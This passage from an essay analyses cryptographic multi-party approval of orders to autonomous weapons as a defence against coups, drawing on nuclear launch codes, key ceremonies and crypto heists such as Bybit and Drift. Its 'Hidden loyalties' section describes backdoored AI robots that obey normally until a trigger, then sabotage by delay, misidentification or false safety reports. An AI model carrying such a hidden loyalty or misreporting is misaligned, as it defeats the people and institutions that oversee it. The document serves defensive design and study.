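| Is the order lawful or wise? | No |
| Is the robot where its sensors place it? | No |
| Can someone operate the weapon without the check? | No |

For most public-key schemes, even the first two answers depend on certain mathematical problems staying hard, and Wright and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware can weaken this assumption over time. The other answers depend on engineering and politics. Chepuri and Srivastava make the same division, noting that a system with practically unforgeable signatures may still fail because the robot confused two rooms, and that a valid signature gives little protection if the signed order is too broad. An order to "restore public order in the capital" might permit almost anything, even with five genuine approvals.

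A combined signature also usually doesn't show which holders took part, which a court would want to know after an unlawful order. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on digital asset custody, separates the question of who approved from whether enough people did. Each member signs individually, and the members also rebuild a shared seal with Shamir's method. Weapons could use a similar double record, but rebuilding the seal would expose it, so each order would need a new seal or a threshold signature instead.

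### Approval rules across branches of government

In a plain 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can authorize an order. If three are ministers and two are legislators, the ministers can authorize it without the legislators. A constitution might instead require the consent of both branches.

Wright and colleagues mention that senior people can receive extra shares, but extra shares cannot express this rule. Suppose two ministers and two legislators hold keys, and an order needs at least one of each. The first minister and first legislator must together hold enough shares to meet the threshold, and so must the second minister and second legislator, so the four people must hold at least twice the threshold. But the two ministers must together hold less than the threshold, and so must the two legislators, so the four must also hold less than twice the threshold. No distribution of shares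 can satisfy both conditions.

Dividing the secret twice solves the problem. The secret 7 can be split into 11 and 13, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. The executive's holders share the 11 among themselves and the legislature's holders share the 13, with a separate threshold for each group. Neither branch learns anything about the 7 from its own number.

Giving each branch its own signing key and requiring both signatures is simpler than splitting one secret key between them. Each branch can then manage its own key holders. But the two-signature rule is stored in the machine's software, where someone with access could delete the requirement for the legislature's signature. With a split key, the machine stores only one public key and has no such rule to delete. However, the two branches must cooperate to create the key, and an attacker could still replace the public key.

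The machines could require a court's signature before acting, or the court could have only a veto. If a signature is required, the court can block an order by doing nothing. With a veto, the machines wait for a fixed time and then act unless they receive a signed refusal. The veto is faster and gives judges less power over ordinary operations, but it fails if the refusal doesn't arrive. Patell and Guest observe, about a different kind of automatic lock, that jamming a signal may be easier than forging a valid one. Plotters who controlled the network, as the KGB controlled Gorbachev's telephones, could block a judge's refusal, and the machines would act as if the judge had consented. For the most dangerous orders, such as deploying armed machines around a parliament, requiring a signature is safer.

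### Many small commands or one large one

Davidson and colleagues propose two ways to keep one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons.

The first approach keeps the existing chain of command. Lower-ranking officers each control a small group of weapons, and a general can move a large force only by persuading or ordering those officers to act. In cryptographic terms, each group would accept only its own officer's key.

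The second approach lets a large group of robots act together but requires several people to approve orders to the group before they take effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals. For example, moving robots at an airport to another gate might need one signature, while sending them to the capital might need five. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

The two designs fail differently. In a force of 10,000 robots, divided into groups of fifty under 200 officers, a plotter facing the first design would need twenty officers to control 1,000 robots, and would risk exposure with every approach to an officer. Davidson thought that this share, a tenth of the force, might be enough for a coup. Under the second design, with three approvals required, the plotter would control no robots after recruiting two officers but all 10,000 after recruiting a third.

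The first design therefore looks safer against a small conspiracy, but even one disloyal officer could be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with fewer than fifty soldiers. The officers are also a weak check if they obey automatically, as missile crews learn to do, or if a general can replace them, as Pakistan's army chief can replace most officers. The second design can include people from outside the armed forces, whom no general commands. It is also better suited to machines that fight as one coordinated group.

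A state could use both officers and outside approvers. Officers would approve routine orders for their own groups, and outside approvers would approve any order that combines many groups or changes their mission. The state would have to define "combines" carefully, because a plotter might send 200 separate orders that each looked routine.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on the AI's behaviour. The switch could stop robots that had joined a coup, but coup plotters who controlled it could stop the robots defending the government.

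### What exists and what is only on paper

In an early proposal, Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, described "codified keys" meant to make autonomous weapons obey the laws of war. Despite their name, the keys do not require a group of people to approve anything. The weapon builds each key from its own sensor readings, including the target's identity, its behaviour and whether it appears hostile. The key then triggers one of fourteen rules, such as attack, abort or ask a human operator. Musandu published no code. If plotters caused such a weapon to classify the presidential guard as hostile, its sensor readings of the guard would help to unlock it.

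The most detailed recent proposal that covers weapons is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha, Myint and colleagues published in November 2026 in *Law at the Speed of AI*. It would register every AI system under an identified legal person and attach machine-readable legal documents to it. For a military system, these would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan, which an officer would sign by approving it. A component called the legal interlock would check each action against the documents before allowing it. If a drone lost contact with its base, a dedicated chip would make these checks, and the drone's authority would end at limits set in the plan.

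AULA includes a form of k-of-n approval. For certain kinds of attack, the interlocks of several named parties would each release part of a credential, and the attack could proceed only when enough parts were combined. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a commander and a legal officer.

Two features of this scheme weaken its protection against a coup. Both approvers in the example belong to the defence organization, so the same superiors might control them. The interlocks are also software, and each can release its part of the credential because the action fits rules its officer approved earlier. An attack could therefore be authorized without either officer considering it that day. Legislators who wanted a real veto would have to require that a person approve each major order.

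AULA is also mostly unbuilt. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not reported the results. They still have to write the technical specification for one of its two main protocols, formally specify the checking rules, and state explicitly which attacks AULA should withstand. They plan a separate paper on autonomous weapons.

General tools for AI agents are at a similarly early stage. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol that records what a human authorized an AI agent to do, but leaves enforcement to other software. Its approvers must currently act one after another, and simultaneous approval is planned for a later version.

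| Proposal | Needs several approvals? | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Musandu | No | Design without code |
| Wright and colleagues | Yes | Working code, timed on small computers |
| *HDP* | In sequence only | Records authority but does not enforce it |
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Yes, if the signed mission requires it | Preliminary tests with two language models, not yet in a robot simulator |
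| Blycha and colleagues | Yes, for designated actions | Simulations under way, specifications incomplete |

Cryptographic signatures are the most mature part of multi-party authorization. A weapon that physically cannot act without them would matter most in a coup, but it is the least developed part.

### Locking out an officer or a whole army

Nuclear locks are the best evidence that a state can build such a weapon, but Patell and Guest write that the comparison is limited because a permissive action link (PAL) determines whether an individual can launch a weapon, not whether the military as a whole can. They still count PALs as evidence that a state can credibly lock certain weapons.

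Both points are right, and the limit matters more for coups. The American government installed PALs to keep control of its own weapons, so it wanted the locks to work. Giving keys to legislators and judges would instead restrain the government and the armed forces, which own the machines, employ the technicians and may come to resent the lock.

Patell and Guest discuss what a state would have to do to convince foreign rivals that its weapons were locked against its own aggressive use. The rivals would need to verify the locks and know that nobody could secretly remove them. The locked weapons would have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, and the state must not be building unlocked replacements. A parliament would be in much the same position as those rivals. If 9,000 of a state's 10,000 robots needed parliament's approval, the other 1,000 might still be enough for a coup.

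## Who makes the keys and who can change the lock

A parliament that holds one of the keys to an armed force still depends on the people who made that key and who maintain the machines that check it. With nuclear weapons, too, somebody has to choose the code, put it into the weapon, replace it periodically and repair the lock. Any of these jobs may give a person more control over the weapon than a formal vote on its use would.

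### Where American codes come from

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, generates and distributes all the codes that unlock and launch American nuclear weapons, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. Its staff run a largely automated process at a partly underground site in Maryland, with a backup site in the western United States. Wiese writes that Strategic Command also helps supply the Minuteman codes. The NSA also prints the president's identification card. Vice's *Museum Exhibit Casually Reveals Upgrade of US Nuke Launching System* reports that the agency makes a new card every day and hides the real code among meaningless characters.

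The NSA has no missiles or launch crews, so a disloyal group there could not fire anything itself. But a group with access to both the card and the unlock codes could help an impostor send an order that looked valid to everyone who received it. It could also prevent the force from launching by distributing codes that did not work. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), the NSA certifies its own software for keys and codes, and the Air Force does not have to certify it again if it runs under the conditions the NSA approved. This keeps the secrets among fewer people but limits outside checks on this part of the system.

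If codes are stored at only one headquarters, an enemy can make the arsenal useless by destroying that headquarters. Storing them at more sites gives plotters more places to look. Suppose a war has a 50 percent chance of destroying each site and plotters have a 1 percent chance of getting into each, with all of these events independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the government loses the code | Chance that plotters get it |
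|---|---|---|
| One copy | 50% | 1% |
| Five copies | 3% | 5% |
| Ten copies | 0.1% | 10% |
| Ten shares, any three of which give the code | 5% | 0.01% |

Secret sharing gives a much better compromise than copying. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that nuclear planners helped inspire its development in the late 1970s, when they feared that a Soviet strike on the leadership would leave the American arsenal intact but useless. They wanted certain combinations of officials or commanders to be able to arm weapons jointly in a crisis. The last row of the table is too optimistic for a coup, because plotters who control a headquarters may be able to enter several sites at once. If one person generated the code before dividing it, that person may also still know all of it.

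### The Minuteman zeros

The people who operate a weapon can defeat its lock by choosing a code that everybody knows. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts a conversation between Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s. McNamara said he had personally seen to the installation of locks on Minuteman missiles and considered them essential. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros, and that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorized it.

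The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the code switches would normally be at 00000000, and its launch checklist includes turning the enabling switch but not entering a code. A step for entering an unlock code first appears in the March 1978 manual.

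According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command removed the enabling code from the launch centres so that one of the two officers could safely sleep during a shift. Higher headquarters would instead send the code with the launch order. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* records that crews moved to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977, which fits this explanation.

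According to the command's own history, crews had the enabling code in the launch centre until 1977. Blair is therefore right on the main point, that the lock gave no protection against the crew, whatever the digits were. The Air Force could argue that zeros were only the resting position of the dials, and *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions a view that they were the use-control code, not the authorization code, but neither would change this conclusion.

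McNamara ordered a lock and the Air Force installed one. But he left the code to a command that worried more about delayed launches than unauthorized ones, and apparently no outsider checked how it was set. A legislature that relied on a lock would need its own engineers to inspect machines in service, because a certificate of installation would not show how the code was set.

### Missiles in Ukraine, codes in Moscow

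When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had 44 bombers and 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads on its territory, but it did not have the codes to launch the missiles. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports that about 30,000 troops served with the missiles. The Ukrainian parliament had claimed authority over every military unit in the country on the day it declared independence, but only President Yeltsin and Marshal Shaposhnikov, in Moscow, had the authority to launch.

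Yeltsin had agreed to decide on any use of nuclear weapons jointly with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. About a month later, in January 1992, Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had secretly decreed that he could act without them in an emergency. If this is true, Yeltsin, who controlled the equipment, had cancelled the other leaders' votes.

Some Ukrainians had seen the danger early. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote Ukraine's 1990 pledge to become non-nuclear, later explained that technology and control systems would tie any nuclear force Ukraine kept to Russia's. "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence," he said. Others wanted to use the weapons as leverage. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) describes how important politicians challenged Russia's claim to be the sole heir to the Soviet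 arsenal and insisted that Ukraine was also a legitimate owner.

Sokov writes that Ukraine discussed a system to block Yeltsin's launch orders. According to Time, Ukraine also stopped Russian engineers from doing routine maintenance on the missiles. Senior Russian officers told the magazine that Ukraine was trying to break the codes, especially those for bombs and air-launched cruise missiles, and would need six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have gained full control in 12 to 18 months. The Russian officers had a reason to alarm Washington, and nobody tested either estimate.

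Ukraine had relevant expertise, since a design bureau and factory in Dnipropetrovsk had produced one of the two missile types based in the country. Engineers who can rebuild a missile's launch equipment may not need the code. But Ukraine could not make warheads. In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, Budjeryn says only Russia inherited the facilities to design and produce them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concludes that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked in a relatively short time.

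Sinovets and Budjeryn found little sign that Ukraine's leaders thought of the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine as a deterrent. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in December 1994, and the last warheads had left for Russia by 1996. Ukraine may never have fully tried to take control of the weapons, so its failure to gain control is weak evidence that the codes were secure.

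Even the shortest estimate, six months, is far longer than most coups last, so codes held elsewhere would probably have stopped a mutinous missile division. Such codes offer much less protection against a state that keeps the weapons for years. A country that bought armed robots from a foreign company could find itself in Ukraine's position if the company kept the signing keys, because the company could then decide whether the robots worked.

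### Four powers over a robot's lock

For a robot that checks digital signatures, the people who could defeat the lock have much the same jobs as their nuclear counterparts.

| Nuclear weapon | Robot | What a disloyal person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the codes | Generating the signing key | Keep a copy and sign orders alone |
| Setting the code in the weapon | Loading the list of public keys the robot accepts | Add another key to the list |
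| Changing the codes | Cancelling and reissuing keys | Cut off honest key holders or replace them with allies |
| Modifying the lock | Updating the software | Remove the check |

The power to update software is the most dangerous because it includes the others. Suppose three of five key holders must approve every order, but one engineer at the manufacturer can approve an update. The engineer could send all 10,000 robots a new program for checking orders that also accepts any order signed with the engineer's own key. The key holders would not have to consent, and they might not notice, because the robots would still obey properly approved orders. The new program could also falsify the robots' logs.

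The number of people needed to seize the force is the smallest number that any route requires. If an order needs three approvals, a change to the list of accepted keys needs two, and a software update needs one, one person can seize the force with an update.

The state cannot abolish the powers to make keys and change locks, because ministers leave office, key holders lose their devices, and engineers find faults that an enemy could exploit. A robot that nobody could update would be safe from a disloyal engineer, but it would also keep every flaw it was built with.

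### A key that nobody has seen

Key holders can remove the danger of a dishonest key maker by generating the key together. Suppose three holders, A, B and C, want any two of them to be able to sign. A chooses the secret number 4, B chooses 9 and C chooses 11. Each divides their number among all three with Shamir's method, by picking a random line through the number and giving every holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they received, modulo 17.

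| Holder | From A (4 + 2x) | From B (9 + 5x) | From C (11 + x) | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 6 | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| B (x = 2) | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| C (x = 3) | 10 | 24 | 14 | 14 |

The key is 4 + 9 + 11 = 24, or 7 modulo 17, but nobody has calculated it. The totals are shares of this key. Twice A's share minus B's gives 30 − 6 = 24, again 7 modulo 17. In practice the holders would use threshold signatures and never assemble the key. Real protocols also let the holders detect anyone who hands out inconsistent points.

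This works only if the holders' devices can be trusted. If one company makes them all, it could rig them to reveal every share. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how American designers dealt with a similar lack of trust when they planned sensors to monitor a nuclear test ban. Each sensor would generate its own signing key after both sides had sealed it, so no official on either side would ever have the key. The designers also considered having one side build several devices and letting the other take some of them apart.

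Inspecting a sample works well when a plotter needs many rigged machines. If 1,000 of 10,000 robots were rigged, inspectors who opened 50 at random would miss them all only about 0.5 percent of the time. But if only 50 were rigged, which might be enough for a small coup, the inspectors would miss them all 78 percent of the time. They would also have to be able to recognize a rigged chip.

A rigged device can even leak its key through valid signatures. Some signature methods use a new random number each time. The device can try random numbers, about a thousand on average, until ten chosen bits of the signature match ten bits of the key. Each signature passes every check, but 26 of them would give an accomplice all of a 256-bit key. Cryptographers discovered this leak while studying a Carter-era plan to put Soviet sensors in American missile silos. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to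 identify one silo among 1,000. Signature methods with no random choice prevent this leak.

### Key ceremonies

A key ceremony is a scripted event at which witnesses watch people generate or use an important key. The best-known ceremonies protect the internet's root zone, the top level of the directory that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the directory, normally holds one every three months at one of two secure sites in the United States. Seven trusted people from the internet community hold credentials for each site, and at least three must take part before the sealed device that contains the key will work. ICANN publishes the script and broadcasts the event.

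An armed force could not broadcast the whole ceremony, but it could admit engineers chosen by the courts and the opposition as witnesses. They could see whether anyone copied the key or used an unapproved device, but they could not see inside the device's chip, which holds the complete root key. The ceremony therefore still relies on the device's manufacturer, unless devices from different makers generate the key jointly.

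ICANN's experience also shows how an emergency can weaken the rules. In April 2020, key holders who could not travel because of the pandemic sent their safe-deposit box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them. This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but if the rules for weapons let staff replace absent key holders, plotters would have a reason to keep the holders away.

Replacing a key can also be difficult. ICANN planned to change the root key in October 2017 but waited a year because some network operators' computers did not seem ready to accept the new one. Robots that missed a key change might reject lawful orders or keep obeying someone whose key the government had cancelled.

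### Who approves an update

Requiring several people to approve each update is the obvious safeguard against a disloyal engineer. The Air Force's rules for nuclear weapon software provide a detailed model. For the most sensitive programs, they require a second organization to look for deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. The reviewers obtain their own tools and write tests that they keep from the developers. They should then rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developers delivered.

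The development and review organizations cannot belong to the same company, and a reviewer cannot join the development team for at least three years. If the reviewers find signs of sabotage, they report directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office. These rules should make it very hard for one engineer, or even one contractor, to hide a change.

The review gives less protection against the Air Force's own leaders. The office that manages the weapon's development chooses the reviewers, with the safety office's approval, and both offices belong to the Air Force. If the reviewers are also part of the government, they and the developers may answer to the same head of a major command. A coup-resistant version would need at least one reviewer whom the armed forces could not choose or dismiss, and the robots would have to reject any update without that reviewer's signature.

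Several reviewers can also be less careful than one. In 2007 an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that the handlers, ground crew, driver, control centre and navigator each skipped a check that could have caught the error, or did it badly. Like the two officers of a launch crew, these checkers were not independent, because people look less hard for a fault when they expect a colleague to find it.

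A hardware root of trust helps enforce the approval rule. This is a small chip, or a program permanently written into one, that runs when a machine starts and refuses to load software without the right signatures. Ordinary updates cannot change it. The chip should also reject old software, or a plotter could reinstall a once-approved version with a known flaw. But if the permanent key leaks, the owner may have to replace the chip in every robot, and anyone who can replace chips can also install one that accepts unapproved software. The weapon must be unable to work without the chip, or a mechanic could wire around it, as was possible with the early nuclear locks.

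The checking program should be small and separate from the rest of the robot's software. Engineers could then update navigation every week without touching the lock, while changes to the lock would need approval from several branches of government. Separation also matters because, under the Air Force's rules, reviewers should be able to read and audit all the source code. They could do this for a short checking program, but not for the AI that controls the robot, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

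### Hidden loyalties

Whoever trains that AI may be able to build in the hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear. The robot would obey properly signed orders and behave normally until a particular signal or situation triggered that loyalty. Checking its orders would not detect the problem, because the orders would be genuine.

A separate checking program, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's design, could stop the AI from attacking without an order or outside the area its order allows. It could do little if the AI misused the freedom a lawful order gives it. A robot ordered to protect a parliament might arrive late, misidentify the attackers or falsely report that the building was safe. If a coup depends on most of the army doing nothing, such failures might be enough for it to succeed.

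Testing may not reveal a hidden loyalty either, because the testers do not know what triggers it. If the trigger were one of about a trillion possible phrases, a team that tried a billion a day would need almost three years to try them all. Researchers might find signs of the loyalty inside the model or in its training records, but someone in charge of the training could alter those records.

A government could also buy its robots from several developers, so that one disloyal developer could not corrupt the whole force. But with three equal suppliers, each would still control a third of the robots, more than three times the share that Davidson thought might be enough for a coup. The suppliers would also have to be independent, because if they all started from the same underlying model, their robots might all inherit the same loyalty.

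### Hacking

An outsider who breaks into the right computers can gain an insider's powers without recruiting anyone. The most valuable targets would be the systems that build and sign updates, since one successful attack there could reach every robot. An attacker might also target the key holders' devices. If those devices were all the same model, a single flaw could expose enough of them to authorize an order.

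AI has made such attacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, could discover and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release and at first limited it to its own staff and selected organizations. A military network with alert defenders should be harder to break into than an ordinary one, but a plotter with such a model would need fewer skilled accomplices.

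Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that rival American agencies test nuclear control devices by trying to break into them. Defenders of robots would need to do this continually, because every update could introduce a new flaw.

The Minuteman system has largely avoided the problem by staying apart from other networks. Officers told Wiese that it is "off the grid" and so old that most modern computers cannot connect to it. Robots that receive orders and updates by radio cannot be as isolated, but the devices that sign those messages can be. If key holders kept their signing devices permanently offline and checked each message on a separate screen, a hacker would find it much harder to steal a key. Plotters might then find it easier to bribe or threaten the key holders than to hack their devices.

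## Collusion, coercion and deadlock among key holders

Key holders can fail through capture, when plotters obtain enough approvals to use the force, or through deadlock, when a lawful order does not get enough approvals to take effect. In a k-of-n scheme, capture takes k holders and deadlock takes n−k+1. These numbers add up to n+1, so raising k makes capture harder but deadlock easier unless the state also adds holders.

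### The arithmetic of five keys

Suppose each holder has a probability p of approving an order for plotters, whether from conviction, for money or at gunpoint, and that one holder's choice has no effect on the others. The chance of capture is the chance that at least k holders do this:

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If q is the probability that a holder refuses a lawful order or is out of reach, the chance of deadlock is:

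P(deadlock) = Σ C(n, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n−k+1 to n

With five holders and p and q both at 10 percent, the chance that exactly three give in to plotters is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. The chance that four or five give in is 0.05 percent, which brings the total to 0.86 percent.

| Approvals needed | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
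| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10 percent figure is illustrative, since nobody has data on how often ministers or judges would give in. Requiring a fourth approval makes capture about 19 times less likely, but it makes deadlock about 10 times more likely, and about one lawful order in twelve would fail. If the holders are independent, adding more of them reduces both risks, and a 5-of-9 scheme brings each down to 0.09 percent.

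Outsiders do not know which end of such a table describes Russia. Sokolski and Tertrais note that some people think a launch requires all three Russian nuclear briefcases, while most informed sources think any one is enough. With the same 10 percent chance for each holder, the chance of capture would be 0.1 percent if all three were necessary and 27 percent if one were enough. The chances of deadlock would be the reverse.

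The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a learned society whose members design schemes like these, had to annul an election in 2025 because nobody could decrypt the result. The election was for seven posts, according to Heise's *WTF*. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the software needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part.

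The society decided to hold the vote again with a 2-of-3 scheme and, according to DIGIT, introduced written procedures for its trustees. If each trustee has a 1 percent chance of losing a key, the new threshold cuts the chance of a failed election from 3 percent to 0.03 percent. But it also lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Heise calls this a slight weakening, which seems fair for a society that can vote again, but a government whose robots did not respond during a coup might not get a second chance.

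### Failures that reach every holder at once

All these figures assume independence. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a single event that captures everyone, such as a raid on a meeting of all five holders, the total risk at three approvals becomes 5 percent plus 95 percent of 0.86 percent, or about 5.8 percent. Requiring all five approvals only reduces it to 5.001 percent, and an 8-of-15 scheme does no better, at 5.003 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the single event, so the designers should work on making it less likely instead of adding keys.

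Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, divided its signing keys among 150 computers called validators and required 100 of them for a signature, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. If a thief had even odds of breaking into each computer independently, the chance of breaking into at least 100 would be about 1 in 37,000. Yet in November 2026 a thief took about $12.6 million, almost everything in two vaults, using valid signatures that the network had never requested, according to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026). The company has not confirmed every step, but its investigation indicates that the thief used one flaw in a networking library that the validators' software relied on, and copied the key shares from the machines.

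Key holders can also share a weakness, and the most dangerous is probably being appointed by the same person, because a leader planning a self-coup could fill the seats years in advance. Pakistan's army chief has this kind of power over the custodians of its nuclear weapons. Staggered terms slow this but do not prevent it. If five holders serve ten-year terms and one retires every two years, a leader who fills every vacancy will have chosen three of the five within six years. It is safer to let the legislature, the courts and the executive each fill some of the seats, provided no party controls all three.

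Dismissing a key holder is quicker than appointing one. A state could delay activating a new holder's key for 90 days, so that nobody could replace three holders on the eve of a coup. But if the old keys stopped working at once, dismissing three of five holders would freeze the force for those 90 days. The old keys would therefore have to keep working until the new ones became active, so a holder dismissed for taking bribes would still have a vote for three months.

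Party discipline can have the same effect without any dismissals. Suppose three of the five holders in a 3-of-5 scheme belong to one party and always follow its leader, who has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot. The chance of capture is then 10 percent, the same as if the leader held the only key. If the leader also has a 10 percent chance of refusing or being out of reach, the chance of deadlock is 10 percent too.

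Key holders who are honest, live far apart and owe nothing to the same person can still make the same mistake if they all depend on the same briefing. A false report that armed men had entered parliament might persuade all of them to send robots there. It would help if each holder had a separate way to check the report, even just the phone number of someone inside the building.

A rule that requires approval from two branches of government is mainly useful against failures of this kind. One such rule requires approval from two of three executive holders and two of three legislative holders. If all six holders are independent, this rule has little advantage over a plain 4-of-6 scheme. It lowers the chance of capture from 0.13 percent to 0.08 percent but raises the chance of deadlock from 1.6 percent to 5.5 percent. The benefit is larger if a president already controls all three executive holders,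 because he then needs two legislators instead of one. If he has a 10 percent chance of winning over each legislator, his chance of getting enough of them is 27 percent under the plain scheme and 2.8 percent under the two-branch rule.

### Collusion

A valid signature does not show whether the key holders were conspiring, so a system has to guard against collusion by making conspiracies hard to form.

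A plotter has to ask key holders for help, and each request risks exposure. In the calculation above, the plotter could ask all five holders and use any three who agreed. If every holder who refused also reported the request, the plotter would succeed only if the first three all agreed, which would lower the chance of success from 0.86 percent to 0.1 percent. A culture of reporting would therefore cut the plotter's chances by a factor of more than eight, without new keys or machines. But holders need somebody safe to report to, and they may not have anyone if the plotter is the head of government.

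The threat of punishment deters key holders less than it would deter a bank employee, because colluding holders expect to go to prison only if the coup fails. Recording who approved each order would still help, because it would make it harder for a holder to wait and see who won, then claim to have opposed the order all along.

### Coercion

A coerced key holder wants to refuse but fears the consequences. The usual technical answer is a duress code, which the holder can enter in place of the real one. The device would appear to work normally but produce a useless partial signature, and it might also send a silent alarm.

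The captors will notice if the robots do not move, and they can demand a small test order before the one they care about. A duress signal therefore mainly delays them rather than stopping them, and it is useful only if it reaches someone loyal. Hostages may also be too frightened to send it, especially if the captors are holding their families.

The designers must also decide whether a duress signal cancels only the sender's approval or the whole order. Suppose plotters capture all five key holders of a 3-of-5 scheme, and each holder has a 50 percent chance of daring to send the signal. If a signal cancels only the sender's approval, the plotters still have a 50 percent chance of getting three valid approvals. If a single signal cancels the whole order, their chance drops to about 3 percent. But the stronger rule also gives every holder a veto, so one disloyal holder could cancel an order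 to defend the government.

Keeping the holders' names secret makes them harder to kidnap, but it also prevents the public from checking whether they are independent and makes whoever has the list a target. A state could instead publish a pool of 50 eligible people and secretly draw five of them by lot. Plotters who seized ten people from the pool at random would have about a 5 percent chance of capturing at least three of the five. But the state would need a way to contact the holders without revealing them, and a plotter inside the communications service could watch where the messages went.

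Spreading the holders across several cities forces plotters to carry out several raids at once, which takes more people and makes leaks more likely. It also makes the system more dependent on communications. Someone who wants a deadlock can cut a distant holder's lines without having to reach the holder, much as the plotters of 1991 cut the lines to Gorbachev's nuclear terminal.

None of these measures does much against slow, legal pressure. A government planning a self-coup could open a tax investigation into one key holder and threaten to prosecute another's son. Duress codes were designed for hostage situations, so they would not cover either case, and both holders might decide it was sensible to retire.

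### Deception

In the best-documented failure of a multi-party scheme, the signers were deceived, not disloyal or threatened. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required at least three people to approve any transfer from its main offline wallet. On 21 February 2025 its signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer, and the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that hackers working for North Korea had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but the request they approved gave the hackers control of the wallet.

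The hackers got in by tricking a developer at the outside company that supplied the approval software, as Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts. They did not need to steal anyone's key, because the signers used their own keys and produced genuine signatures. Requiring five or fifty signers would not have helped if all of them had relied on the same approval page.

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who says the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on their separate hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues agree that a careful check could have prevented the theft, but they note that the details were hard to read and that Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of the same unusual type before. They put much of the blame on a wallet that could do far more than Bybit needed. A simpler one, able only to transfer funds,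 could have displayed each request in plain terms.

This is a strong reason to keep the list of possible military orders short. A holder should never be able to mistake an order to guard an airport for one that changes who controls the robots. The holders' devices should also come from different makers and receive the order by different routes, so an attacker would have to falsify several displays in the same way. Rivas and colleagues suggest adding an automatic check against fixed policies. Unlike a human holder's judgment, this check would not be affected by fatigue or by a familiar-looking page.

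The April 2026 theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, shows how timing can make deception easier. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve a change. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the thieves tricked two members into signing transactions that would hand over administrative control. Signed transactions on that network normally expire after about 90 seconds, but a special feature kept these valid indefinitely. The thieves used them weeks later and took about $280 million, as Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports. TRM Labs, an investigation firm quoted by The Hacker News (2026), blamed the council's move to an arrangement with no waiting period, which removed the platform's "last line of defense".

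A low threshold, approvals that never expired and changes that took effect at once all made Drift faster to run, and an army would want that speed too. But an army would have more time than a cryptocurrency firm to stop an attack. A thief needs one valid signature and a few minutes, while plotters need the robots to keep obeying them until the country accepts the new government. Key holders who saw on television that "protecting parliament" meant locking the members inside could withdraw their approval, if the scheme allowed it and they knew how. Binance, another exchange, did not know how to revoke the thieves' access when it was robbed of $6.3 billion in October 2026. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company lost valuable time working this out during the attack.

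### Who gains from a frozen force

Deadlock is a safe failure only if the robots are the country's only serious force. If plotters also have soldiers, police or a private militia, a deadlock leaves them with the only forces that can act.

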